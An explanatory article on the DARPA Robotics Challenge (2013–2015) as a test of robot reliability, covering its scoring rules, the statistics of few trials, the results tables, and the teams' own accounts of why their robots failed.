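# The DARPA Robotics Challenge as a reliability benchmark for embodied AI under unfamiliar conditions

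## The Robotics Challenge and what a reliability test has to measure

The DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) was a prize competition for disaster-response robots that ran from 2012 to 2015. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which backs high-risk technology for the US Department of Defense, organised it and funded some of the teams. Universities, companies and government laboratories entered robots that drove a utility vehicle, opened doors, turned valves, cut through walls and crossed rubble while their operators sat out of sight. The robots found these jobs very hard, though they are easy for a healthy adult, which makes the DRC an attractive benchmark for robots that run on artificial intelligence. But a fire service or plant operator needs a reliability test that estimates how often a robot will fail in a building it has never entered, whereas a contest only needs to pick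 a winner over a couple of days.

### Why DARPA started the contest, and what it wanted

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident of March 2011 motivated the challenge. According to DARPA's *DRC Trials 2013 Countdown* (2013), lethal radiation kept people from entering the plant to turn a valve that could have vented hydrogen, and the hydrogen later exploded. Gill Pratt, who managed the programme, similarly said in Robohub's *DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge a practical step forward* (2013) that workers tried to vent the reactors in the first 24 hours and had to turn back. He concluded that because nobody knows where the next disaster will strike, a response robot must cope with a site built for people and with whatever tools are there.

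On its programme page, DARPA gives the goal as "human-supervised ground robots" for complex tasks in dangerous, damaged places, and adds that people who are not robot experts should be able to supervise them over a poor radio link. This division of labour is called supervised autonomy. In DARPA's example on the contest website, the operator gives the command "Open the door", and the robot finds the handle, applies the right force and moves its limbs without further help. Under teleoperation, a remote person directs each movement. On the same website, DARPA described a robot that could manoeuvre in places "it has not previously encountered" without extensive reprogramming. Unfamiliar conditions were therefore part of the DRC's purpose from the beginning, whether or not its events tested them.

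The challenge had three events, starting with a simulated contest, the Virtual Robotics Challenge, in June 2013. At the Trials in Florida that December, 16 teams used real robots to attempt eight separate tasks, with one try and 30 minutes for each. Pratt compared those robots to one-year-old children. At the Finals in Pomona, California, on 5–6 June 2015, 23 teams attempted eight tasks in one continuous course, and three completed all eight. The robots still showed only modest autonomy. In the preface to *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2018), Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma report that operators generally left the robot only the simplest single actions, such as reaching for a valve.

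### The simulated contest of 2013

The simulated event came closest of the three to a reliability test. Teams controlled a software copy of Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, in three tasks: getting into a vehicle, driving it and getting out; walking across mud, hills and rubble; and connecting a hose to a spigot and turning a valve. Teams did each task five times under different conditions, for a total of fifteen timed runs. Each run was worth up to four points (Kohlbrecher, Conner and colleagues, 2013, *Overview of Team ViGIR's Approach to the Virtual Robotics Challenge*). Of the 126 registered teams, 26 qualified and 22 scored any points.

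DARPA's draft *Virtual Robotics Challenge Technical Guide* (2012) set out a plan to move the obstacles, the tools and the robot's starting position between runs, so that no team could train its controller on one known layout. Friction would also vary, to simulate rain, ice, spills and loose gravel, and DARPA declined to give teams a range for it. Communications would vary in delay, data rate and dropouts. Robohub's *DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge results* (2013) reports that in the contest itself, data took half a second to make the round trip between operator and robot, and the total data allowance for a run ranged from 900 megabits down to 60. DARPA's draft *Virtual Robotics Challenge Rules* (2012) gave every team the same five configurations of each task and made disclosing them before the results were out grounds for disqualification.

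The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) won with 52 points out of 60. Team ViGIR, a German and American group, came sixth with 27. Both teams published their scores for each run.

| Task | Team IHMC, runs 1–5 | Team ViGIR, runs 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Rough terrain | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 2, 4, 4, 4 |
| Hose and valve | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 |

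### Capability and reliability

IHMC's driving scores show why a single success is weak evidence of reliability. In the fourth run, the team's simulated robot got into a vehicle, drove the course and climbed out for full marks, which showed that it was capable of the task. But it earned full marks in only two of five runs. Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017) describes what went wrong in the first two. The robot lacked a firm grip on the steering wheel, or the vehicle was in reverse, or the handbrake was still on, and time ran out.

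Reliability is how often a system succeeds, and how badly it fails, over repeated attempts in stated conditions. A score can miss how badly it fails. In one of IHMC's terrain runs, the robot fell on the hills for no reason the team could explain, got up and finished, and it scored the same four points as in a clean run. A fall in a simulator wastes some time, but in a reactor building it might destroy the robot and leave a wreck that blocks the corridor for the next one. DARPA's draft rules gave zero for any run in which the robot took three shocks above a set threshold, on the grounds that hard falls endanger both the machine and the people near it.

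The words "in stated conditions" matter just as much, because a claim that a robot turns valves 95% of the time has no clear meaning until someone specifies which valves, at what height, in what light and with how much human help.

### From guided robots to learned ones

Engineers wrote most of the DRC robots' behaviour by hand, and operators made the judgements. In the 2013 walking task, IHMC's operator did all the planning, and software kept the robot balanced. The operator laid out footsteps on a map of the terrain, and the software coloured them by risk. For the hose task, the team recorded sequences of commands and tied them to a graphic of the object, which the operator lined up with the real one. Each command appeared on the screen before the robot carried it out, so the operator could change or skip it. IHMC had also written software for autonomous driving but ran out of time to integrate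 it, so its operators drove with the arrow keys.

Another entrant, the University of Washington, used a more general method, described in *Symbiotic Optimization of Behavior* (2015). Its controller recalculated the robot's movements about 30 times a second, searching for those that scored best on a cost function, a formula that penalises, for instance, the distance between the hand and its target. The team designed these functions in advance, and the operator chose among them from a menu. The operator also located the object for the robot by laying a 3D model of it over the camera picture until the two matched. The team reported that the system did worse in the contest than they had hoped, partly because they lacked time and partly because the official simulator had inaccuracies.

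A learned policy replaces much of this. It is a controller, usually a neural network, trained to map what the robot senses to what it does. In one common training method, people guide a robot through a task many times and the network learns to reproduce their movements. In another, the network tries out movements in simulation and an algorithm reinforces the ones that earn a reward. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "close the red valve", and outputs robot movements. Developers typically start with a model already trained on text and images from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots. They hope its broad knowledge will carry over to objects that aren't in the recordings. "Embodied AI agent" is the wider term for any AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot body.

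This changes what a test has to measure. When IHMC's robot encountered a stiff valve in 2013, a trained person was watching and could adjust. If a learned policy works without supervision, it has to make any adjustment itself. Engineers also cannot read through a neural network as they would a script to see how it will handle an unfamiliar valve, so they have to test it.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar conditions

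Conditions are unfamiliar if they differ from those a system was trained or practised on. This is hard to establish for learned policies, because the training data of a large VLA may be too big for anyone to know everything in it. The term "unfamiliar" also covers very different situations, and a valve is a useful example for distinguishing them.

**A known factor changes.** For example, the robot has turned this kind of hand-wheel before, but now the wheel sits lower on the wall, the light is poor, or the stem has rusted and takes twice the force to turn. The 2013 contest tested this thoroughly. One of IHMC's hose runs combined a high-friction valve with a spigot close to the table, and the team still scored all four points.

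**The object or the task is new.** For example, a robot that has only operated round hand-wheels may face a valve with a lever, or a robot that knows how to close valves may have to find which of several is leaking. More practice on stiffer or lower hand-wheels may not help at all. The simulated contest did not test this kind of unfamiliarity, because every team knew the three tasks months ahead.

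Conditions can worsen during a familiar task. A robot may be halfway through turning the valve it expected when the radio link drops or a tendon in its hand snaps. DARPA varied communications from run to run in 2013, but it did not list broken parts among its variations.

The line between a changed factor and a new object is not sharp. A slightly smaller hand-wheel is a changed factor, but a sufficiently different one is a new object. Still, the distinction prevents a common overreach, in which a developer varies the lighting and friction and then claims that the robot copes with unfamiliar conditions in general, although success with changed factors is weak evidence of success with new objects.

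### Four demands on a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test that lets people compare systems. A useful benchmark for reliability has to meet four requirements, and the DRC's record includes examples of how a test can fail to meet each one.

A reliability test has to measure what it is meant to measure. Team ViGIR scored 18 points out of 20 on rough terrain, almost as many as the winner. Kohlbrecher and colleagues describe how its robot did much of that course sitting down and crawling backwards, because the walking controller that the organisers supplied could not cross the mud. This was a sensible way to get across bad ground, and the points are fair as a measure of that ability, but they are not evidence of good walking. Scores also depend on the human operators. IHMC held try-outs for its operators, required them to reach full marks with high probability, and retested them whenever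 the software changed, so its 52 points reflect the performance of the robot and its operators together.

The test should also give similar results when repeated. This was the weak point of the Finals, where each team had two runs. Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, who wrote the organisers' account of the event in the same 2018 volume, concede that with so few attempts, chance played a significant role in the rankings. They suggest that ten or more runs would have given firmer results, but say this would have extended the event from two days to two weeks.

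The test must also separate better systems from worse ones. A task that every team fails or every team passes is no help in ranking them. In 2013 the total scores clearly separated IHMC, which finished 13 points ahead of the runner-up, but not the teams further down. The teams from fourth to eighth place scored 30, 29, 27, 25 and 24, and a single run was worth up to four points. If ViGIR had not lost two points in its second terrain run, it would have tied for fifth.

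Finally, teams should not be able to pass the test by rehearsing it. Spenko and his co-editors think the Finals were vulnerable to this. There were few possible tasks, so teams could practise each one directly, and the interruptions to communications followed a predictable pattern. Several teams reported failing because of late, minor changes to a task, as one would expect if their systems were fitted closely to the version they had practised. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose settings the organisers keep from the developers until the run.

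The second and fourth demands conflict, because the easiest way to repeat a test exactly is to publish every dimension of it, and developers can then build for those dimensions. In 2013 DARPA compromised by giving all teams the same configurations and keeping them secret during the contest. This stops a team from memorising a layout, but not from preparing for the whole range of likely layouts. IHMC built its own practice courses with steeper hills, mud pits of increasing friction, a heavier hose connector, a lower table and a smaller, stiffer valve. Developers of learned policies do much the same when they randomly vary friction and object positions during training in simulation. Such preparation is legitimate and probably good engineering, but it means that a held-out valve of slightly different stiffness may no longer be unfamiliar.

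### How much a flawless record proves

Suppose a robot attempts a task *n* times and succeeds every time. How low could its true success rate still be? If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*^*n*. When that chance falls below 5%, a flawless record would be a surprising piece of luck. The value of *p* at which it equals exactly 5% is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound:

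lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For two successes in two attempts the bound is 22%, so a team that had completed the whole course in both its runs at the Finals would have shown, at this level of confidence, only that its robot succeeds more than about one time in five. The ten runs that Krotkov and colleagues had in mind would raise the bound to 74% if all ten succeeded. It takes 29 successes without a failure to reach 90%. At the Trials, with one attempt at each task, a perfect performance gives a bound of 5%. A robot that succeeds in both of two attempts may well be excellent, but two attempts are too few to rule out that it is poor.

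The formula applies only when every attempt succeeds. A single failure lowers the bound and requires a longer calculation. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the success rate stays the same throughout, and contests often violate both assumptions. IHMC's driving scores rose from 1 to 4 over five runs. The operators may have been learning, or the later configurations may have been easier, but the scores alone are not enough to tell. IHMC's five full scores on rough terrain would give a bound of 55%, but only if the five courses DARPA chose were a fair sample of the terrain the robot would meet.

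## The 2015 Finals: eight tasks and how they were scored

Each robot attempted the course twice, once on Friday and once on Saturday, with one hour for each run. DARPA built four identical courses on a fairground, so up to four teams could run at once. The robots carried their own power and had no safety line to catch them. Their operators could not see them directly, and nobody on the field could tell the operators anything about the robot or the course except that the robot had scored a point.

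### The course

*The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, the journal version of the organisers' account, gives the dimensions of each task and the exact criterion for awarding its point (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017).

| Task | What the robot faced | When it earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive | A utility vehicle in a lane 6.1 m wide, with two sets of barriers at 45° that ruled out a straight path; forward driving only | Both rear wheels had crossed the finish line |
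| 2. Egress | Getting out of the vehicle and reaching a marked square, 2 m by 2 m; an optional step about 13 cm high | Everything touching the ground was inside the square |
| 3. Door | A door with a lever handle, opening away from the robot; a real gap of about 85 cm and no raised threshold | All contact with the ground was past the threshold |
| 4. Valve | A hand-wheel 26 cm across, opening anticlockwise, with a strip of tape to show its position | The tape had gone round at least 360° |
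| 5. Wall | A drill or a spiral saw on a shelf, and a circle about 20 cm across on a 13 mm sheet of drywall | No part of the circle was visible |
| 6. Surprise | A job for the hands that DARPA kept back until the event and changed overnight | The day's job was done |
| 7. Rubble | A lane 1.6 m wide and 2.4 m long, containing either loose debris or concrete blocks tilted at 13° | All contact with the ground was past the end of the lane |
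| 8. Stairs | Four steps, each 17.8 cm high, with a rail on the left only | All contact was on or above the top step |

DARPA removed some of the difficulty in advance. Before each run, a team had five minutes, without tools, to adapt the vehicle to its robot. Some teams attached knobs to the steering wheel, others added handles or platforms to make climbing out easier, and some robots rode sidesaddle. This seems reasonable, since a rescue crew could do the same with a vehicle parked outside the danger zone, but it means that robots earned the driving point in a vehicle prepared for them. The cutting tools stood upright on their shelves, fully charged, with the bits fitted and the speed set to maximum. A robot that dropped one could pick up another.

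Every task was scored by where something ended up: the wheels, the feet, the tape or the drywall. Two referees would seldom disagree about whether a strip of tape had gone all the way round. But a robot could reach the right end state in almost any manner, and at least one earned the egress point despite tumbling out of the vehicle. A robot that cut out nearly all of the circle got no point for the wall task.

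Robots could earn the rubble point by crossing either debris or tilted blocks, which required different abilities. In the debris lane, trusses, timber and plastic pipes lay in the same marked positions for every team, and robots on wheels or tracks pushed through them in 4 minutes 47 seconds on average. Robots that crossed the blocks had to place each foot carefully and needed 7 minutes 40 seconds. Krotkov and colleagues concede that the debris was relatively easy to bulldoze, and that a more difficult pile might have favoured other robots. Several robots that took the debris lane, including the winning team's, never attempted the blocks. A buyer who needed a robot for uneven ground could not tell from the points alone which of them could cross it.

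### Skipping, falling and starting again

A team could skip the driving task and send its robot along a bypass at least as long as the driving lane. This lost the team two points, because only a robot that had driven could attempt egress. A team that drove but did not want to risk the robot climbing out could have people move it and lose only the egress point. The door was mandatory. The next four tasks, which DARPA classed as indoor, were the valve, the wall, the surprise and the rubble. Teams could skip tasks in this group, as many did with the wall, but a robot could not go back once it had started on the stairs.

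If a robot fell or got stuck, its team could ask for a reset, walk onto the course and set it upright. At least ten minutes then had to pass before the run resumed. DARPA's original plan, announced in June 2014, was to ban human intervention and require a fallen robot to survive the fall and get up by itself. Only one robot managed this at the Finals, so most falls would probably have ended the run under that plan.

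Resets therefore gave DARPA more data, because a robot that fell at the door could still attempt the valve task. A reset took up to ten minutes of a team's time but no points were deducted, so it mattered less to teams with fast robots. KAIST, the South Korean university team that won, finished its best run with more than 15 minutes to spare, so its robot could have fallen once, waited the full ten minutes and still scored eight out of eight. Tartan Rescue, from Carnegie Mellon University, had less than five minutes to spare in its best run and might have lost a point after the same fall. In a reactor building, such a fall would have meant losing either robot, because robots are sent where nobody can go in to pick them up.

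### A radio link that improved with time

During the outdoor tasks (the drive, egress, the door and the stairs), the robot could send its operators about 300 megabits per second with a delay of around ten milliseconds, which is ample for live video. Indoors, this link opened only in one-second bursts, separated by blackouts of 1 to 30 seconds. A second link stayed open throughout and carried 9,600 bits per second in both directions. One burst could carry as much data as the slow link could in almost nine hours. Operators could always send short commands and receive the robot's joint positions, but they saw its surroundings only in snapshots.

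The blackouts were long at first, became steadily shorter, and stopped about 45 minutes into the run. DARPA wanted robots with more autonomy to pull ahead early, while leaving teams that relied on teleoperation a chance to score later. This made sense for a contest, which might otherwise have left many teams with no indoor points, but it distorts the scores as a measure of reliability. A robot that reached the valve after 15 minutes had to turn it despite long gaps in what its operators could see, while one that arrived after 46 minutes had an easier task because its operators could see without interruption. Both got one point. Resets probably added to the distortion. Because the length of the blackouts depended on the time elapsed in the run, a robot that fell after 30 minutes would have resumed ten minutes later with a better link than it had before the fall.

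The blackouts also separated autonomous robots from guided ones less neatly than the design suggests. The University of Bonn's team, NimbRo, chose fairly direct control. According to MIT Technology Review, nine people controlled the robot in different tasks, and at one point a team member steered it with a virtual-reality headset and a gesture-tracking system. NimbRo had seven points after 34 minutes, well before the blackouts ended and sooner than any other team that finished with seven. IHMC came second, and *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), the institute's history of its control software, describes the team's robot as performing the eight tasks "under scrupulous direct teleoperation". As in the simulated contest, the scores reflect robot and operators together and give little indication of how the same robot would have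 done with an untrained operator or with none.

### Results

DARPA gave one point for each completed task and counted only the better of a team's two runs. It broke ties by the time at which each team scored its last point. Time spent after that point did not count, so a team could not improve its time by stopping early.

| Points | Teams, with the time of the last point (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|
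| 8 | KAIST (44:28), IHMC (50:26), Tartan Rescue (55:15) |
| 7 | NimbRo (34:00), RoboSimian (47:59), MIT (50:25), WPI-CMU (56:06) |
| 6 | DRC-Hubo at UNLV (57:41) |
| 5 | TRACLabs (49:00), AIST-NEDO (52:30) |
| 4 | NEDO-JSK (58:39), SNU (59:33) |
| 3 | THOR (27:47), HRP2-Tokyo (30:06), ROBOTIS (30:23), ViGIR (48:49) |
| 2 | WALK-MAN (36:35), Trooper (42:32) |
| 1 | Hector (2:44) |
| 0 | Aero, Grit, HKU, Valor |

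This format has several strengths. Every team faced the same course under the same completion tests, and none saw the actual stages until it arrived. Scores covered the full range from 0 to 8 and averaged 4.0, so the course was neither too easy nor too hard to tell the teams apart. Unlike separate tests, a single run also accounts for the way damage, lost time and battery drain from one task affect the next, as they would in a real building. Because DARPA removed the safety lines used in 2013, the Finals also showed how often the robots fell.

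The robots fell often. Krotkov and colleagues count 14 falls in official runs on the Friday and 12 on the Saturday. They note that the total of 26 is just over half the number of runs, but some robots fell more than once, so this does not mean that half of the runs included a fall. Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, was the only one to get back up and carry on without human help.

The robots were also slow. In informal tests before the event, a person of no particular athletic ability completed all the tasks in about two minutes, roughly 20 times faster than KAIST. The robots spent some of their time waiting while operators worked out what they were looking at. They also moved slowly, because most teams kept them balanced at every moment. Krotkov and colleagues regard this caution as a logical result of the rules, since a fall meant losing at least ten minutes. But speed still mattered at the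 top, where three teams tied on eight points and their times alone determined which received $2 million, which $1 million and which $500,000.

### What the better of two runs conceals

A worked example shows how much the choice of the better run can flatter a robot. Suppose that a robot succeeds at each task 90% of the time, and that the tasks are independent. The chance that it completes all eight in one run is

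0.9^8 = 0.43

so most of its runs will include at least one failure. If only the better of two runs counts, the chance of a perfect score is

1 − (1 − 0.43)^2 = 0.68

The same robot would complete the course on both days only 19% of the time. Luck also strongly affects the ranking. If two teams entered identical robots of this quality, exactly one would finish with a perfect score in 44% of contests.

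Pellerin (2015), writing for the US Department of Defense's news service, reports that one team had a perfect score after the first day in Pomona. This was Tartan Rescue, and Carnegie Mellon University (2015) describes that Friday run as the team's best, despite several mishaps. According to Scientific American, KAIST and IHMC both completed all eight tasks on the second day. The teams in first and second place therefore each seem to have had one perfect run and one imperfect one, and the official table lists only the perfect one. At 95% confidence, one success in two attempts is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. For two successes in two attempts, the lower bound is 22%.

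The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a later contest with nearly the same rules, gives a second example. In it, a remote person acted through a robot. Teams earned a point for each of ten tasks, plus up to five points from judges, and the organisers counted the better of two days and broke ties by time. *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023), the account of the winning team, NimbRo, reports that four systems completed all ten tasks but only two did so on both days. The final scores did not show that the other two had failed to repeat their best performance.

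Counting the better run is defensible because the system may improve between runs, as teams repair things overnight and operators learn. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024) compares the two runs to judge how dependable the scores were, and finds that a few teams gained two points on the second day, usually after more operator training, a hardware change or a software tweak. In that case the better run fairly describes what the team could do by the end, but it doesn't estimate reliability, because the improved system has had only one run. The two days are also not really independent, because a robot can start the second day with damage from the first. That would make two failures in a row more likely than the calculation above assumes, and a perfect score in at least one run less likely.

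WPI-CMU, a joint entry by Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, probably lost the most from this rule. Its builders, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, set out to avoid any failure that would need people to step in. Their robot attempted every task, earned 14 of the 16 points available over the two days and never needed a reset. No other team did all of this, yet WPI-CMU came seventh. A team with eight points on one day and five on the other would have finished ahead of it while completing fewer tasks in total. A fire service choosing a robot might well prefer WPI-CMU's record to any other team's.

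The score also did not reflect a robot's condition at the end of its run. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* describes how IHMC's robot reached the top of the stairs to complete a perfect second run. Its operators then had it walk in a triumphant circle, but falls the previous day had damaged its hip, and it lurched to one side and later powered down without warning. The team lost no points because the robot had already earned the last one. On a real mission, it would have been stranded at the far end of the building.

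The organisers thought that two runs left much to chance, but according to Krotkov and colleagues, a longer event would have been a hardship for teams and staff and needed a much larger budget. DARPA could have improved the published results at almost no cost by printing both scores for each team, with the number of resets beside them. Readers could then have seen which results held up on a second attempt.

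### How a sequence hides the difficulty of later tasks

Because the tasks were arranged in sequence, it is difficult to tell which of them were hard. If all eight were equally difficult, every robot had a 90% chance at each, and the first failure ended the run, about 21 of the 23 teams would earn the point for the first task, the drive, and only about ten would earn the point for the last, the stairs. The stairs would appear much harder than the drive only because fewer robots had reached them.

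At the Finals, teams scored most often on the drive and least often on the wall, with the stairs, the rubble and egress also near the bottom. Krotkov and colleagues warn against reading this as an order of difficulty. Every team had to start with the drive or bypass it, and earlier mishaps kept robots from later tasks or used up the time for them. Krotkov and colleagues still think it reasonable to conclude that the wall was among the hardest tasks, because many teams chose to skip it and others tried and failed. Egress was probably among the hardest too. It was the second task, so breakdowns later in the course cannot explain its low total, although some teams may have declined to try it.

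Dividing successes by attempts would only partly solve the problem. The robots that reached the stairs were mostly the better ones, so their results there would overstate the success rate of the whole field. Teams also chose which tasks to attempt, and presumably avoided the ones they expected to fail.

Time limits can also obscure why a team failed a task, as they did in the Avatar XPRIZE. *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* (2023) attributes the drop in completion over the last three tasks to a lack of time as well as to difficulty. Two runs ended during the fifth task, a long drive across the course, because the teams had started late or struggled with the previous task, according to *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition*. The results still record both runs as failures at long-distance navigation, so a developer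 who used such figures to decide what to work on could easily pick the wrong component.

Testing tasks in sequence is still useful. If a rescue depends on all eight steps, the success rate of the whole chain matters most, and it can be low even when each step looks good. Even at 95% per task, a third of full runs would include a failure. Finding out why a mission fails takes both full runs and separate tests of each task.

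### The Trials used different rules

At the Trials, eighteen months earlier, DARPA had tested the eight tasks separately. Each had its own 30-minute slot, so failing on the ladder did not affect a team's attempt at the door. A robot earned one point for each of a task's three stages, such as going through three doors in turn, and a fourth if it completed all three without physical help. The maximum was therefore 32 points, including eight for avoiding intervention.

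The fourth point came closer to measuring reliability than anything in the Finals scoring. A robot that completed a task but needed one rescue lost a quarter of the task's points, however fast it was. At the Finals, it would have lost ten minutes and perhaps nothing else. Partial credit also separated robots that an all-or-nothing rule would have scored the same. A robot that got through two of the three doors scored two points, while one that never touched a handle scored none.

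Scoring each task separately also showed what each team was good at. SCHAFT, a Japanese company, won the event with 27 points and had the best result in four tasks, but DARPA gave the valve award to Team THOR, which scored only eight points overall. The vehicle award went to WRECS (later WPI-CMU), which finished 16 points behind SCHAFT. Someone who needed a robot to close valves would have learned more from the task awards than from the final ranking.

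But the Trials had their own weaknesses. Robots attempted each task only once, so the results gave no information about repeatability. They could use power cords and wired links, and safety lines caught them if they fell, which made falls far less damaging than they would be in the field. Each task also started afresh, so the Trials didn't show whether a robot could last through all eight. The Finals instead required robots to do the whole course without any cables in one hour, a quarter of the time allowed at the Trials.

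The change of rules makes it hard to say how much the robots had improved since the Trials. According to DARPA (2013), Gill Pratt recalled at the closing ceremony of the Trials that he would have been thrilled if even one team had scored half the available points. Four did, and the average across all 16 teams was 30%. The average at the Finals was 50%, but that figure uses the better of each team's two runs, and both the tasks and the set of teams were different from those at the Trials. Krotkov and colleagues write of great strides since the Trials, and they are surely right, because robots that had needed cables and four hours were now working without cables in one hour. But to measure how much more reliable the robots had become, DARPA would have had to run some of the same tasks under the same rules at both events.

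The order of the teams is easier to compare. Ten teams qualified for the Finals through the Trials and entered both events under the same name or as a direct successor. The Trials scores come from DARPA and Vision Systems Design's *Google’s Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge*, which lists all the teams. SCHAFT is missing because it withdrew to work on a commercial product.

| Team | Trials, December 2013 (points out of 32) | Finals, June 2015 (points out of 8) | Place at the Finals |
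|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Tartan Rescue | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| MIT | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| RoboSimian | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| TRACLabs | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| WPI-CMU (as WRECS in 2013) | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Trooper | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| THOR | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| ViGIR | 8 | 3 | 16 |
| KAIST | 8 | 8 | 1 |

Apart from KAIST, the order hardly changed. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.92 for the other nine teams and 0.49 with KAIST included. Nine teams is a small sample, but agreement this close would be unlikely if luck had decided most of the places. The nine teams finished in nearly the same order under two sets of rules that differed in almost every respect, so both events must have measured something real, though not necessarily a property of the robots. An organisation with good engineers and plenty of time to practise will tend to do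 well under any rules. Krotkov and colleagues point out that the top three teams at the Finals had taken part from the beginning and employed full-time professional staff, though they don't claim this caused their success.

KAIST tied for ninth place at the Trials in Florida, with eight points out of 32, and won the Finals in Pomona. It won with a new robot, built using what it had learned at the Trials, that could walk on its legs or kneel and roll on wheels at its knees. The two results therefore describe different versions of KAIST's system.

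## Why robots that worked in practice failed at the Finals

KAIST's new robot won the Finals but had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one the team had practised with. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected this and similar cases for *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* by asking every team what had caused its falls, failed attempts, long pauses and operator errors. They also used the videos and their own observations from Pomona.

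The people who built a robot usually know best why it failed, but their reports have limits. Teams took part voluntarily and diagnosed their own failures. Atkeson and colleagues also had a stake in the outcome, since they built WPI-CMU's robot and wanted to settle an argument with Carnegie Mellon's other team about why its robot had fallen and theirs had not. In a 2018 version of the paper, they call their observations anecdotal because there were few teams and the robots differed so much. The reports can show that a kind of failure happened, but not how common it was.

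### Small changes and hidden faults

| Team | What went wrong | What differed from practice |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST | Problems with the drill | A slightly longer bit |
| Tartan Rescue | Problems with grip | Variations in friction |
| AIST-NEDO | A fall while coming off the tilted blocks | The robot's estimate of the ground height was 4 cm out |
| WPI-CMU | Settings that had long been stable needed retuning | Perhaps battery power, which the team was using for the first time |
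| WPI-CMU | Forearm motors overheated and shut down | Unknown |
| NimbRo | Motors overheated | Unknown |
| IHMC, MIT, WPI-CMU | Software bugs caused falls or poor performance | Possibly nothing |

Only the drill bit and the friction clearly differed from practice, and neither differed by much. AIST-NEDO's robot measured the ground wrongly, which could also have happened during practice. The bugs had gone undetected through extensive testing in simulation and on real robots in replicas of the course. IHMC had about 3,300 automated tests of its code by the Finals and still missed a bug. A robot can therefore fail in a new place for reasons unrelated to the place, and the score does not distinguish these failures from those the new place caused.

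WPI-CMU could retune its settings because the team had time with the robot in Pomona before its runs. A fire crew arriving at a burning plant would not have that time, so the team's score measures how well a robot performed after engineers had adapted it to the site.

IHMC also used an Atlas robot and powered it through a cable during development. The team had one two-hour session with the battery before competing and noticed no difference in performance. WPI-CMU only suspected that the battery caused its trouble. If it did, the same change affected one team's controller and not the other's, so the effect of an unfamiliar condition depends on the controller as well as the site.

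Communications also failed in ways that teams had not planned for. On the Saturday, WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where the link should have been fully open, and the clock kept running. Atkeson and colleagues admit that they could easily have programmed the robot to continue on its own. They believed that Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, also lost contact that day and crashed the car it was driving.

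In *Developing a Robust Disaster Response Robot* (2018), Haynes, Stager and colleagues, who built CHIMP, blame their own communications software, which dropped commands. They had designed safeguards to stop the car if communications dropped out. If both accounts are right, the safeguards failed in nearly the situation they were meant for, perhaps because the link was losing commands rather than failing completely.

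### Thirteen clean rehearsals, then a fall

On the Friday of the Finals, IHMC's robot fell on the rubble and again on the stairs, even though the team's preparation looks like a model of how to test for reliability. In the month before the Finals, the team repeatedly stopped development to rehearse the event with remote operators, restricted communications and noise. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2018) reports that three operators took the robot over a mock version of the rubble 13 times and succeeded every time. The mock course was harder than the one in Pomona because it was 34% higher and 40% longer and had no flat areas.

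The formula for a flawless record gives a lower bound of

0.05^(1/13) = 0.79

so the rehearsals supported a success rate of at least 79%, at 95% confidence, on the mock course. The fall does not contradict this. A robot that succeeds 79% of the time would fail at least once in two attempts 38% of the time, and even one that succeeds 95% of the time would do so in about one case in ten. The results alone cannot show that the robot was less reliable in Pomona than at home.

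The team's account of the fall gives better evidence that the setting mattered. An operator commanded a bad step, and others watching agreed with it. Johnson and colleagues think they became overconfident when the course looked much easier than they had expected. Their software could warn of steps that were out of reach, but the warning was reliable only on flat ground. They had also built a function to block such steps, but disabled it because operators found it too cautious.

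Thirty more clean rehearsals would have raised the bound to 93%, but none would have tested what operators do when the course is easier than expected. Practising on harder ground was probably a safe way to prepare the walking software for easier ground, but the operators were also part of the system, and the easier course affected them differently.

On the stairs, the team was almost out of time. A red bar on the operators' screen showed that the foot was badly placed, and the robot was visibly wobbling, but they commanded another step anyway and it fell. Johnson and colleagues call this case much simpler to analyse, but Atkeson and colleagues, citing IHMC itself, report that an undetected bug also contributed. Both accounts may be true, so assigning the fall a single cause would mean choosing between operator error, time pressure and software.

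IHMC also listed the 19 errors over the two days that could have lost it second place, a kind of record that few teams published. Only two ended in a fall. Nine happened during the Saturday run, which earned a perfect score, and a person helped resolve all nine. In one, the door latch was stiffer than expected, and the automatic routine failed until the operator adjusted it. In another, the operator saw in a preview of the movement that an arm was about to hit the stair rail. In the same run, the walking software sped up seven steps to prevent possible falls, because damage from the day before had made the robot less steady.

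Practice records can also make a robot look worse than it is. Haynes and colleagues chart 64 practice attempts by CHIMP at the wall task, of which 26 failed. The most common causes were a poor grasp of the drill and an incomplete cut, with six failures each. The team kept changing the software during this period, and the success rate improved as they did. The overall success rate of 59% is therefore an average over many versions of the system and may not be accurate for any of them.

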